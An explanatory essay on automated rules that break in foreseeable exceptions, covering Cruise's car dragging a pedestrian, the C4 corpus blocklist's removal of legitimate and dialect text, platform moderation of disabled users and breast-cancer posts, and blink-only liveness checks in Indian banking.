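The car dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. Her body resisted the movement and made a wheel spin. The mismatch between the wheels' speeds triggered a fault state that stopped the car 8.8 seconds after it first hit her. The software still had not recognized that anyone was there. Koopman, citing Quinn Emanuel's report, says that without the fault, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

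A wide-angle camera on the car's left side had her feet and lower legs in view the whole time. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds, when it was already pulling over. According to Cruise's notes of a later interview, one of them said you could "see and hear the bumps".

### What the pull-over rule assumed

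The rule makes sense after most collisions. In 33 of the 37 earlier incidents involving Uber's cars, another vehicle had hit the test car. After such a collision, a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause a second one. The industry calls the goal of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that, despite the name, this means a stable stop, not necessarily the safest option.

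Cruise's engineers had also allowed for collisions with people. The collision software treated everything that was not a vehicle as a person, so Exponent does not count the failure to recognize the woman as a cause of the pull-over. That default was much safer than Uber's, which treated an unidentified object as something stationary that it could mostly ignore.

But the emergency stop depended on the software detecting where she was. The software failed to identify a frontal impact, so it applied the rule for a less serious collision and the car drove on. Reiter's travel program also fell back on a default, but a wrong guess about a home town only means some replanning. A car that has just hit someone and lost track of her should not move without evidence that nobody is underneath. Koopman argues that the car should at least have waited for approval from remote staff. Exponent accepts that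 an attentive human driver would not have driven on without investigating.

Perception and mapping therefore gave the rule false information, and the rule turned that information into movement. The car had no safety driver who could have intervened. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that had contributed, so repairing broken parts would not have prevented the dragging. (A later section covers safety standards for systems that work as designed but cannot handle a foreseeable situation.)

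Most of the management failures that Quinn Emanuel describes came after the crash. By the next morning, Cruise's leaders knew that the car had dragged the woman. In meetings with regulators that day, they played or tried to play a video of the dragging, but did not mention the dragging aloud. Poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing the video clearly. Quinn Emanuel did not find that Cruise's leaders had set out to mislead anyone, but blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. On 24 October, California suspended Cruise's permit to run driverless cars.

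In November, Cruise recalled the collision software on 950 vehicles. The company said an update would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) quotes this claim in the summary of its investigation. Cruise did not explain in its recall report how the update works, so it is unclear whether the software now locates impacts more accurately or makes the car stay put by default.

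Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If 950 cars each drove 100 miles a day (an illustrative figure), they would cover 10 million miles in 105 days and 100 million in just under three years. A large fleet can repeatedly encounter an exception that no engineer is likely to see in testing.

### A child in Santa Monica, January 2026

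Regulators are now examining how driverless cars behave both before and after they hit someone. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Bloomberg's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Hit Child Near Elementary School* (2026) reports that the child had run across the street from behind a double-parked SUV. The child suffered minor injuries.

In the notice that opened its investigation, NHTSA asks whether the car was cautious enough, given how close it was to a school at drop-off time and the presence of children. That question covers both whether the car braked promptly once it detected the child and whether it should have slowed beforehand in case someone ran out. Investigators will also look at Waymo's "post-impact response".

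Waymo defends the car's braking. According to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, the company says the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact, and that by its own model an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. Even if the model is right, 17 mph may have been too fast for that street at that hour.

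The NTSB has also opened an investigation and has not yet determined the probable cause. According to its preliminary account, a Waymo remote assistance worker in Michigan called emergency services and later gave the car directions to the kerb, where it stayed until the police came. This is close to what Koopman recommended after the San Francisco crash, but the account does not show whether Waymo's software would have waited without human instruction.

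## Word blocklists that remove legitimate text

Many moderation systems remove any text that contains a word on a list. In 1996, AOL's profanity filter stopped residents of Scunthorpe, a town in northern England, from opening accounts because the town's name contains an obscenity. Matching whole words instead of strings of letters prevents most cases of this "Scunthorpe problem", but it still doesn't account for how the writer uses a word.

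The best-documented example is the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, a collection of web pages that Google researchers built to train language models. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) describes how they started with one month of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Most of it was menus, error messages and other useless text, so they cleaned it with hand-written rules. The last column of the table gives illustrative exceptions to these rules.

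| Rule | What it assumes | Legitimate text that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a page that contains any word on a bad-word list | Useful pages never need these words | Advice on safe sex |
| Delete a line that does not end in a full stop, question mark, exclamation mark or closing quotation mark | People write in punctuated sentences | A poem or a list of ingredients |
| Delete lines under three words and pages under five sentences | Useful text has some length | A short public notice |
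| Delete a page unless a language detector is at least 99% sure that it is English | A page has one language, in a form the detector knows | A page in English and Spanish |
| Delete a page that contains a curly bracket | Only computer code uses curly brackets | A maths lesson about sets |

The language rule can fail people who write in a dialect. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, ran a popular language detector on American tweets. It classed 13.2% of tweets in African American English as non-English, compared with 7.6% of tweets in English associated with white speakers. The researchers then read 300 tweets that this detector or Twitter's own had labelled non-English, and only three clearly were.

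C4 used a different detector with a strict cutoff. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) lists cutoffs of 50% to 70% for several other corpora, although scores from different detectors are not directly comparable. It also found that language filters can remove English pages from countries where English is not the main language.

### A list made for a search box

The bad-word list came from Shutterstock, a stock photo company that used it to filter search suggestions and recommendations. *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer* (2024) quotes the question the company used to choose the words: "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?"

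Wrongly flagging a word does little harm in a search box, because a customer who needs a picture for a sex education leaflet can still type the word. When Google's researchers reused the list for C4, they deleted every page that contained even one word on it.

Google published scripts for rebuilding C4, but running them costs thousands of dollars. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) produced versions with and without the word list, keeping all other rules the same. By comparing the two, they could recover the pages that only the list had removed.

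By their totals, the list deleted about 30 million of 395 million pages, which is 7.6% of the pages but 21% of the text. The deleted pages averaged about 1,400 tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks), and the surviving pages about 430. A long page has more chances to contain a listed word, so the list is more likely to delete a medical handbook than a short advertisement.

### What the list deleted

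Dodge and colleagues had a program sort 100,000 of the deleted pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Sixteen clusters, containing 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, law, politics, religion, gaming and infant care.

This does not mean the rule's precision was 31%. Some of the other clusters contained hate speech, which the list was also supposed to catch, and a page of sexual health advice could have landed in a sexual cluster. The audit includes no overall count of harmless pages.

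The team also searched for 22 patterns of identity words, such as "women", "Muslim" and "gay", and measured how strongly each went with deletion. Their measure was pointwise mutual information:

PMI = log [P(term and deletion) / (P(term) × P(deletion))]

The score is zero if the list deletes pages with the term at the average rate, and positive if it deletes them more often. The terms with the highest scores were "lesbian", "gay", "bisexual", "homosexual" and "heterosexual". That "heterosexual" is among them suggests that the list removes discussion of sexuality in general. One likely reason is that the list includes "sex", which matches "same-sex marriage" if the program treats the hyphen as a word break.

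Dodge and colleagues read a sample of 50 deleted pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". They judged 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages to be neither offensive nor sexual. Most of the sampled pages were therefore the kind the blocklist was meant to remove. The sample is small, though, and even with 50 pages for each word, 36% is compatible with a true rate of about 24% to 50%.

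### Whose English the list deleted

The largest differences were between varieties of English. The list deleted 42% of pages that a statistical model classed as African American English and 32% of those classed as Hispanic-aligned, but only 6.2% of those classed as White-aligned. The team did not check how many pages in each group were legitimate, so these figures are not false-flag rates.

The model came from Blodgett and colleagues, who trained it on 59 million tweets from 2013. They matched each tweet's location to census figures for a neighbourhood of about 600 to 3,000 people. The model learned which words were associated with each of four racial and ethnic groups, and it allowed for one person writing differently in different tweets. For a new text, it estimates how much of the wording fits each group, without any information about the writer's race.

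The Hispanic figure is the least reliable, because Blodgett and colleagues were unsure what their model had learned for that category and limited their own analysis to the African American and White categories.

The African American figure has problems too, because a model trained on tweets may misread web pages. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers of African American English to judge C4 pages that the model had put in that category. The readers found features of the dialect in 45% of the pages the model had given a probability of 50% to 60%, but in only 23% of those it had given more than 90%. Many of the mislabelled pages were lists of search terms and names of artists such as Lil Wayne.

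Song lyrics and reclaimed slurs may push the 42% up further. Before the list was applied, nearly 15% of the pages labeled African American English shared phrases of at least eight tokens with hip hop lyrics, which often contain listed words. A reclaimed slur can make the model more likely to give a page that label and also trigger the page's removal.

The direction of the finding still looks right. Deas and colleagues used separate software to check for 17 grammatical features of the dialect, such as leaving out "is" in "he running". All 17 became rarer after blocklist filtering. This test is only partly independent, since the same dialect model had selected the pages.

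### Why the deletions are hard to see

Deleted pages leave no trace in the finished corpus, so the corpus alone doesn't show what the blocklist removed, as in the worked example with 100,000 records. The model classifies only 0.07% of C4's pages as African American English, and a reader could mistake that figure for the dialect's share of the web, when the blocklist may have lowered it.

The writers don't find out either. They never submitted their pages to Google, so they receive no rejection to appeal, unlike many people whose photographs a social media platform takes down.

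The list affected the vocabulary of T5, the language model for which Google built C4. That vocabulary came from the cleaned text, so it has no single entry for "sex", and T5 splits the word into "s" and "ex".

Outsiders can check even less when a company doesn't describe its filters. For *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports, mostly on language models. They list ten models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, whose reports mention no filtering of harmful training text.

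Dodge and colleagues expect models to work less well for people whose writing is missing from the training data. This is plausible, but the effect is hard to separate from other causes. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) found that recent models, including GPT-5.5, still reason less well about questions in African American English than about the same questions in standard English. Yang traced differences to several stages of building a model but did not test data filters.

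### The case for a list

Google's researchers had good reason to filter, because the web contains a lot of pornography and abuse, and a language model learns to imitate its training text. A computer can check a page against the list of about 400 words almost instantly, while one person spending ten seconds a page would need about 42 working years to read the 30 million pages that the list deleted.

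The list also removed some unsuitable text, as intended. Deas and colleagues had readers judge pages in African American English from both versions of C4. The readers found text that was unsuitable for a model to generate, or that reinforced stereotypes, more often in the unfiltered version. But they judged 28.9% of the pages in the filtered version unsuitable too. Many of these pages contained listed words with changed spellings or asterisks in place of letters. The readers agreed about what was unsuitable only slightly more than chance would predict, so the percentage is rough.

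The list's low cost is a weaker reason to use it unchecked. At the same ten seconds a page, someone could have read 1,000 deleted pages in under three hours and would almost certainly have noticed the medical and legal ones.

A developer with plenty of text may also decide that losing some good pages doesn't matter. *Fietje* (2024) describes a Dutch language model whose training data excluded every document containing a listed word. The list included "zak", which can be an insult but also means "bag". The paper acknowledges that the list is strict, but justifies it on the grounds that the text was meant to be high quality and was only used to train an existing model further. Discarding good text is easier to defend for Dutch as a whole than for a dialect that makes up less than a thousandth of a corpus.

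### What later corpora did

According to *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024), the makers of the multilingual version of C4 also used C4's blocklist, and Meta included C4 in the training data for its first Llama model.

Later teams dropped some of the rules. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes a much larger corpus whose makers tested several of C4's rules by training models on the filtered text. The punctuation rule scored highest of any single C4 rule on one benchmark, but they rejected it because it removed too much text. They kept the curly-bracket rule and did not adopt the word list.

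Many developers now use classifiers, which learn from examples what to remove. A toxicity classifier scores how abusive a text seems. A quality classifier scores how closely a text resembles a chosen standard, such as Wikipedia, or how educational it seems. *Apertus* (2025), a report on an open language model, describes a toxicity filter for web text. The filter exempts FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb that a classifier had already selected for educational content.

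### Whether learned filters remove the same groups' text

Deas and colleagues ran 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on equal numbers of web pages in African American and White-aligned English, and 13 were more likely to remove the African American English pages. The dialect's share of pages was about 0.03% in FineWeb and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu. These dialect labels came from the same unreliable model, and an educational filter should drop lists of search terms. Still, the filtering that replaced the word list has left even less of this text.

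The results for women are different. Stranisci and Hardmeier counted the mentions of named people that each filter removed from samples of Common Crawl. Their "post-colonial" group covers people from formerly colonized countries and some ethnic minorities in the West.

| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
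| Toxicity classifier from the Dolma corpus | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Quality classifier, Wikipedia as the standard | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality classifier, pages popular on Reddit as the standard | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The word list and the toxicity classifier removed mentions of women more often than mentions of men, while the quality classifiers did the reverse. Pornography explains part of the gap for women, since "pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed. The quality classifiers can't replace the harm filters for removing abuse, since the one based on Reddit deleted 45% of all sentences but kept 69% of those that the other filters had flagged as harmful.

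A follow-up paper, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), reports that C4's word list flagged 76.8% of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of sentences that mentioned cisgender (non-transgender) people. Both figures are high because the comparison covers only sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged, so they are not removal rates for the web as a whole.

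Two linguistics students also judged 500 of the study's sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that the filters had flagged. The researchers had chosen many of the sentences because the systems disagreed on them, which probably raised that figure. A learned filter can make the same kind of mistake as a blocklist. Dolma's classifier, for example, flagged a sentence about how doctors examine warts. All four filters passed an advertisement for call girls in Hyderabad.

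Quality filters may also explain why some models handle queer slang badly. *SLAyiNG* (2025) took sentences containing slang terms and compared how well a model trained on Dolma predicted them with the scores Dolma's filters gave them. The model's performance was related to the quality scores but not to the toxicity scores. This is only a correlation, and rare words are hard to predict in any case.

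Writing style is one possible explanation. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model reword 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. The average score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49 on a scale of 0 to 5, and about 6% of the pages went from rejection to acceptance. The study did not compare groups of writers, but a filter that rewards one style puts people who write in another at a disadvantage. Consistent with this, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes an earlier finding that quality filters trained on Wikipedia and pages popular on Reddit tend to favour text from wealthy, educated and urban areas.

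Two of the three filters that did not disfavour African American English in Deas and colleagues' test used Wikipedia as a standard, so resemblance to Wikipedia cannot be the whole explanation. A classifier has no blocklist entry, such as "sex", that an engineer could delete, so its makers have to test it on each group's text. A later section describes similar testing for moderation systems.

RedPajama-v2, the web collection from which Deas and colleagues took their test pages, makes such testing easier because its makers filtered relatively little and stored filter scores alongside the pages. A developer can set a cutoff, read the pages that fall below it, and change it before training a model.

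## Platform rules about which bodies may be shown

Word lists filter text without regard to its context, and social media companies have a similar problem with pictures of people. Under their rules about bodies, the companies have hidden or removed posts by disabled users, cancer campaigners and clothing sellers.

### TikTok's rule for users likely to be bullied

In December 2019, Köver and Reuter described leaked moderation guidelines from the video app TikTok in *TikTok curbed reach for people with disabilities*, published by the German news site Netzpolitik. They reported that moderators had to limit the reach of users "susceptible to harassment or cyberbullying based on their physical or mental condition", with facial disfigurement, autism and Down syndrome given as examples in the guidelines. A moderator had about half a minute to decide whether someone in a video had such a condition.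 For autism this was largely guesswork, since a 15-second clip seldom gives a reliable sign of it.

Moderators marked these videos "Risk 4", which made them visible only in the country of upload. For a user in Germany, this cut the potential audience from about a billion people to 5.5 million. TikTok was stricter with users it considered especially vulnerable. Their videos came up for review after 6,000 to 10,000 views and received the tag "Auto R". After a certain number of views, these videos no longer appeared in the For You feed, the recommendations users see when they open the app. TikTok did not delete the videos or tell the users about the restrictions.

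Moderators also kept a list of 24 "special users" whose videos received this tag regardless of content. Some mentioned a disability in their profiles or hashtags, and others were fat. Many displayed a rainbow flag or described themselves as lesbian, gay or non-binary.

A TikTok spokeswoman told Köver and Reuter that the company had adopted the approach early on to counter bullying. She said that it "was never intended to be a long-term solution" and that more nuanced rules had replaced it. The leaked documents show that the old rules applied until at least September 2019. TikTok did not say whether it had consulted disability organizations. A source inside the company said that staff had objected repeatedly and that managers in China had dismissed their concerns.

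Most of these restrictions were intended rather than misfires. TikTok named the people whose videos it wanted to limit, so an auditor who compared the moderators' decisions with the guidelines would have marked the hiding of a video by someone with Down syndrome as correct. The rules misfired only when a moderator guessed wrongly about a person's condition, and there are no figures for those cases.

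The bullying that the rule predicted did sometimes happen. Annika, a kindergarten worker on the list, posts videos of herself dancing. After two went viral, strangers told her to kill herself. But the same attention raised her following from 800 to 10,000, and she said people who saw her as a role model had made her stronger. Constantin Grosch of the disability group AbilityWatch argued that measures against bullying should restrict the bullying and not its targets. TikTok could at least have made the limit a setting for users to switch on if they wanted protection.

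### A breast-cancer post on Instagram

In October 2020, a user in Brazil posted a pink picture on Instagram for Pink October, an annual breast-cancer campaign. It contained eight photographs of symptoms with short descriptions, and five of the photographs showed uncovered female nipples. A nudity classifier used by Instagram's owner, Facebook (now Meta), removed the post without human involvement.

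The user appealed to Facebook and then to the Oversight Board, which Facebook had created to review such decisions. The Board's rulings on individual posts bind the company, but its wider recommendations do not. The Board overturned the removal in *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, published in January 2021. The company's written rule banned "uncovered female nipples except in the context of" certain situations, including breast cancer awareness, so the post clearly fell under an exception.

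Facebook restored the post in early December, after the Board had selected the case, and argued that there was nothing left to decide. It also asked the Board to consider only the outcome and not whether a person or a machine had made the decision. The Board rejected both arguments. The user had missed the whole October campaign. And when software removes posts by itself, the policies are "essentially embedded into code", so a published exception doesn't help users if the software cannot apply it.

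The Oversight Board based its reasoning on human rights law, which requires rules to be clear. Instagram's guidelines, which the removal notice cited, allowed photographs of mastectomy scars and breastfeeding but did not mention breast cancer awareness. The law also requires restrictions to be proportionate. The Board accepted that platforms need automation, especially to remove child abuse images and intimate pictures shared without consent. But separate rules already covered those images, so the need to remove them did not justify careless enforcement of the adult nudity rule. Because that rule treats female and male nipples differently, its errors fall mostly on women.

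The Board and Meta disagree about why the classifier failed. The Board said the system had not recognized the words "Breast Cancer", which appeared on the picture in Portuguese. Meta denies this in *Case on breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, saying that the model does take text on images into account but had been exposed to few breast-cancer posts because they are so rare compared with prohibited nudity. Meta added that it could not exempt every post containing the words, because some people use them to get prohibited pictures past the filter. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without access to the classifier, but the risk of evasion is a good reason not to exempt posts for containing a keyword alone.

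Meta also said that it typically lets software remove posts only when the software is at least as accurate as human reviewers. If Meta measures accuracy across all nudity decisions, software can easily pass this test while failing on rare posts. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 of 100,000 nude pictures are breast-cancer posts and the rest break the rules. A classifier that removes everything is 99.9% accurate, though it deletes every breast-cancer post. Reviewers who keep all 100 breast-cancer posts but make mistakes on 1% of the others are only about 99% accurate, so the classifier passes the test.

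### What Meta changed and measured

Meta added breast cancer awareness to the exceptions in Instagram's guidelines. Meta (2021) reports that it also made keyword-based improvements to its software early that year and launched a model in the third quarter that predicts whether nudity appears in a health context. Because of these software changes, human reviewers now assess some posts that the software would previously have removed.

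Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* reports that better text detection sent an extra 2,500 posts to human review in 30 days of February and March 2023. The Oversight Board's *Q1 2023 Transparency Report* says the health model sent another 1,000 in 28 days of March and April. Together, the two rates come to about 120 posts a day.

The change affected many posts, but these figures don't measure how many were legitimate. Meta did not report what the reviewers decided, and some of the posts may have come from people using the words to evade the filter. In its *2022 Annual Report* (2023), the Oversight Board called the 2,500 figure "difficult to contextualize" without a denominator. Neither period included October, when breast-cancer posts are probably most common.

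The Board had also asked Meta to keep auditing a representative sample of its automated removals. According to the Oversight Board's *Breast Self-Exam*, Meta said it already did this but published nothing to demonstrate it. Such an audit would measure the precision of the removals, but not the false-flag rate for health posts.

Meta began telling users whether a person or software had led to a removal. But it declined to guarantee human review of appeals against automated nudity decisions, saying that people already reviewed most of these appeals.

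Wrongful removals continued after these changes. The Oversight Board describes an animated video on breast self-examination that a woman in Spain posted in 2014. Meta removed it nine years later, when fewer than 500 people had viewed it. The rule quoted in the decision covers "imagery of real nude adults", so a cartoon arguably should not have needed an exception. The Oversight Board's *Testicular Cancer Self-Check Infographics* describes how Meta removed a British cancer survivor's instructional drawings five years after he posted them. The Board could not establish why either removal came so late. Meta may have run newer software over old posts, but this is a guess.

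The Oversight Board's *Breast Cancer Awareness Content* (2025) covers fifteen more posts, from October and November 2024, by users in eleven countries. Six were illustrations of symptoms, five showed mastectomy scars and nipple tattoos, and four combined pictures with personal accounts of the disease. Meta restored all fifteen after the Board raised them. The decision does not show how many of the original removals were automatic, and an error rate cannot be calculated from fifteen successful appeals alone. Still, the posts include images that a test of ordinary photographs would miss, such as a tattooed nipple on a reconstructed breast.

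### The same trousers, standing and seated

Femia (2025) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, explains that paid posts on Meta's platforms must meet the company's advertising standards as well as the rules for ordinary posts.

The New York Times' *Why Is Facebook Rejecting These Fashion Ads?* (2021) describes how Facebook's automated checks repeatedly blocked companies that sell adaptive clothing, which is designed for disabled people. The checks most often applied the rule "Listings may not promote medical and health care products and services", which was partly meant to protect users from false medical claims and fake products.

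Maura Horton sold trousers in one cut for standing and another for sitting. Between November and January, she submitted four series of advertisements to Facebook. Each time, Facebook approved the picture of a standing woman and rejected the one of a woman in a wheelchair. Horton told FashionUnited, in *Facebook algorithms hurt independent brands serving disabled market*, that the two advertisements had the same wording, product description and caption. In an email, Facebook called the rejected trousers "medical related in nature".

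This is close to a controlled experiment, and the wheelchair is the most likely trigger. If so, the software based its rejections on an object in the picture rather than the product for sale. But the photographs may have differed in other ways, and Facebook never said which feature caused the rejections.

Other cases suggest other triggers. Facebook rejected a hoodie printed with "I am immunocompromised — Please give me space" as a medical product, possibly because of the words. Under its adult content policy, it rejected a photograph of a woman in a wheelchair showing how a bra worked. Two companies found that Facebook accepted one size of a shirt or shoe and blocked another. If the listings were otherwise identical, a wheelchair in the picture can hardly explain the different decisions. The products may have scored so close to a cutoff that small differences in the data changed the result.

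Appeals were slow, and winning one did not prevent the next rejection. Horton waited about ten days each time for Facebook to admit its mistake. Facebook did not tell sellers which word or part of an image had broken the rule, so they had to guess what to change. A spokeswoman told The New York Times that appeals were largely automated too, and did not explain what would get a person to review a case. One company hired an advertising agency partly because the agency could get someone at Facebook on the phone.

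Alexandra Herold, who ran an online marketplace, said that Facebook had flagged at least 200 of her roughly 1,000 adaptive products. If Facebook's rules permitted all the flagged products, it wrongly flagged at least 20% of her stock. This is one seller's count, and no comparable figure exists for ordinary clothes. Another company, which sold insulin pump belts and ostomy bag covers, said Facebook rejected about half of its advertisements, but those products are closer to medical equipment.

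Facebook apologized, restored several listings and said it was improving its systems. By then, some sellers had stopped advertising there, and others had removed the words that described their products. One had to cut so many keywords and hashtags that customers could hardly find the advertisement. Such workarounds can make a rule look more accurate, because sellers who expect a false flag stop submitting the listings that would cause one.

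Advertisers still complain of uneven treatment. The Independent reports that Meta restricted an advertisement for a libido supplement aimed at menopausal women but allowed one for a treatment that promised men relief from erection problems. The two advertisements used different words and sold different products, so they are weaker evidence of uneven treatment than Horton's pictures.

### Where the exceptions failed

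| Case | What went wrong | Confirmed | Inferred or disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok's vulnerable users | The rule had no exception for people who wanted an audience | The wording and the limits, from leaked documents | How often moderators misjudged a person's condition |
| Instagram's breast-cancer post | The exception was in the policy, but the classifier did not apply it | Software removed the post, and the company admitted the error | Why the classifier failed |
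| Facebook's clothing advertisements | The software apparently ignored what was for sale | The rule applied and the company's apology | That the wheelchair was the trigger |

Each failure needs a different repair. TikTok had to change its policy, because better software would only have found disabled users more reliably. Instagram's policy already allowed the post, so the company had to improve the classifier or send doubtful cases to human reviewers. Facebook's software needed to distinguish the product from the person wearing it, but the rule did not need an exception for trousers, which are not medical products.

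Human reviewers can fail to apply an exception. The Oversight Board's *Eating Disorder Awareness Posts* (2025) concerns two Instagram posts that software flagged and people removed. In one, a user described recovering from an eating disorder. In the other, a mental health professional paired hurtful remarks about thin people with kinder alternatives. Meta's policy allows users to share experiences and raise awareness, but the reviewers decided that both posts promoted eating disorders. The reviewer of the second post could see only one of its images.

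On appeal, one reviewer for each post found it acceptable. A second reviewer then tried to check it, but the images did not load, and Meta kept the original decision. The professional also lost access to live video and advertising for 30 days. The policy still included the exception, and a reviewer had applied it correctly, but Meta's appeal process defaulted to removal.

The Oversight Board suggested that Meta keep a calendar of awareness campaigns and adjust its enforcement around them. The Board's analysis of more than 18,000 posts found that material on eating disorders increased sharply during the annual awareness week. The sample contained only posts that were still visible, so it could not show how many Meta had removed. Meta answered none of the Board's 14 questions in this case, though in early 2023 it had fully answered 53 of 56 across the Board's cases.

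In 2026, the Oversight Board considered two videos in which women had filmed sexual harassment on buses in India and Brazil. Human reviewers had removed both, according to the Board's *Board Calls On Meta To Protect Content On Women's Safety*. Meta's policy on sexual exploitation made an exception for raising awareness of unwanted touching, but not of other kinds of harassment. In the Brazilian video, a man held his clothed genitals while sitting beside the woman. Meta's internal guidance banned any video of public masturbation that identified the person, even if the user had posted it to condemn the behaviour. The reviewers may therefore have followed their instructions, as TikTok's moderators did.

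Meta restored both videos with a warning screen and an age limit but stopped recommending them, a restriction similar to TikTok's "Auto R" tag. The Oversight Board accepted the warning screen and age limit but objected to the ban on recommendations, because campaigners use the platform to reach people who do not already follow them, including legislators. It asked Meta to stop tying that ban to the warning screen.

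## Identity checks that require a blink

When someone opens a bank account from home, the bank has to check that the face on camera matches the portrait on the identity document. It also has to check that the face belongs to a living person who is there at that moment, because a photograph or video of the right person would match the portrait too. This second test is called a liveness check. Che (2026), in *Facial Differences and Biometric Identity Check Barriers*, distinguishes active checks, in which the user has to blink, smile or turn their head, from passive ones, which analyse the image itself, for example its depth, the texture of the skin or the way light from the screen reflects off the face.

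An active check relies on a photograph being unable to respond to a prompt. Its plausibility rule is that every live person can make the requested movement. Companies often apply this as a hard rule, so a customer who does not blink cannot open an account. Like the pose templates that give everybody two wrists, the rule does not account for people whose bodies work differently.

More people are likely to face such checks. In *Mexico’s new banking rules signal a new era for biometric identity verification*, Aragon (2026) reports that Mexico now requires liveness detection in banking to counter fraud that uses AI.

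### The customers who were refused

In July 2023, Pragya Prasun, who had survived an acid attack, went to a branch of ICICI Bank in India to open an account. According to NDTV's *She Could Not Blink For Bank KYC*, staff insisted that she blink, which she could not do. A liveness check like this one replaces an employee who can see that the customer is alive, but the staff deferred to it even though she was at the branch in person.

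Prasun and other survivors with severe eye burns petitioned India's Supreme Court in 2024. They said they had been unable to open bank accounts or buy SIM cards because they could not blink for a "live photograph". The Court heard their case together with a petition from Amar Jain, who is completely blind, about daily difficulties in opening accounts, making transactions and proving his identity for government schemes.

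Blind customers faced other obstacles besides the blink. Apps required them to centre their face in a frame without spoken guidance, read out a code from the screen, or use a one-time password within 30 seconds. Many blind people sign with a thumbprint, but the companies did not accept an image of one. The central bank's rules also banned prompting during the check, so a relative could not help.

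### A blink that no regulator required

India's Prevention of Money Laundering Act of 2002 requires banks to verify their customers, a duty known as "know your customer", or KYC. Rules made under the Act in 2005 describe a digital version, in which an official meets the customer and takes a "live photograph" with the bank's app. The app must reject pictures of prints or videos. The Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, repeated this procedure in its 2016 KYC direction, which also allows verification by video call. On the call, a trained official varies the questions to make sure that the conversation is live.

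The Reserve Bank told the Court that neither procedure requires a blink. The pensions regulator and the Department of Telecommunications said their rules did not make blinking the only test. The securities regulator, SEBI, listed other signs of life that firms in its market use, including nodding, facial expressions and holding up a one-time password to the camera.

The regulators may have been right about what their texts said, but this did little to help the survivors. As the petitioners pointed out, none of the KYC guidelines defined "liveness". Companies had to define it themselves when they built their apps, and many accepted only a blink, though customers could have met the requirement in other ways. The Reserve Bank's direction already said that a bank's policy on accepting customers should not shut out disadvantaged people, but the software did not apply this safeguard, just as Instagram's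 software did not apply its written exception for breast-cancer posts.

Telecom customers who couldn't blink had previously been able to use paper forms, but the department ended paper-based checks from 1 January 2024 to make the process more secure. Until then, probably nobody had noticed that the forms served as an unwritten exception to the blink rule. Prasun complained on 12 February, and five weeks later the department reopened the paper route for disabled customers, with no live photograph or blink required.

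### The judgment

The two judges of the Supreme Court of India decided both cases on 30 April 2025. In *Pragya Prasun & Ors. versus Union of India & Ors* (2025), they accepted that identity checks are needed to prevent fraud and money laundering. The petitioners count as disabled under an Act of 2016, which entitles them to "reasonable accommodation", meaning necessary adjustments that do not impose a disproportionate burden. The Court had already held that accessibility is part of the right to life under Article 21 of the constitution. Because people now reach banking, healthcare and welfare largely through digital services, the judges concluded that digital access is "an intrinsic component of the right to life and liberty".

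The judges also relied on the constitution's guarantees of equality, which they read as requiring the state to make digital services usable by disabled people and others who are often left out, such as older and rural people.

The 2016 Act allows unequal treatment if it is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". A regulator could have defended the blink test on this ground, but none did. The authorities did not dispute the petitioners' complaints and offered to help find a solution. The judges therefore never had to weigh the fraud that a blink test prevents against the harm it does, so their judgment is a weaker guide for courts elsewhere if a bank argues that the test is proportionate.

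The Court gave 20 directions. The main ones match the obstacles that the petitioners had described:

| Obstacle | Direction |
|---|---|
| An app accepts only a blink | The Reserve Bank must tell firms to adopt other ways of checking liveness |
| Telecom companies stop using paper forms | The paper route must stay open to the petitioners and people in a similar position |
| Software rejects an application | A designated officer must be able to override the rejection |
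| Companies refuse thumbprints | Firms must accept an image of a thumbprint |
| Designers overlook blind users | Firms must have regular accessibility audits and include blind people in testing |
| Customers must repeat the check at each firm | Customers may authorize firms to share a completed check through a central registry |

The power to override the check matters most in cases that nobody has foreseen, because a person who can look at the whole case does not need a complete list of exceptions. An engineer can add alternatives to a blink, but turning the head will not help someone with a paralysed neck, and reading out a code will not help Jain.

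### What the regulators changed

SEBI acted first. According to TaxGuru, SEBI issued a circular on 23 May 2025 ordering all the firms it supervises to comply with the judgment.

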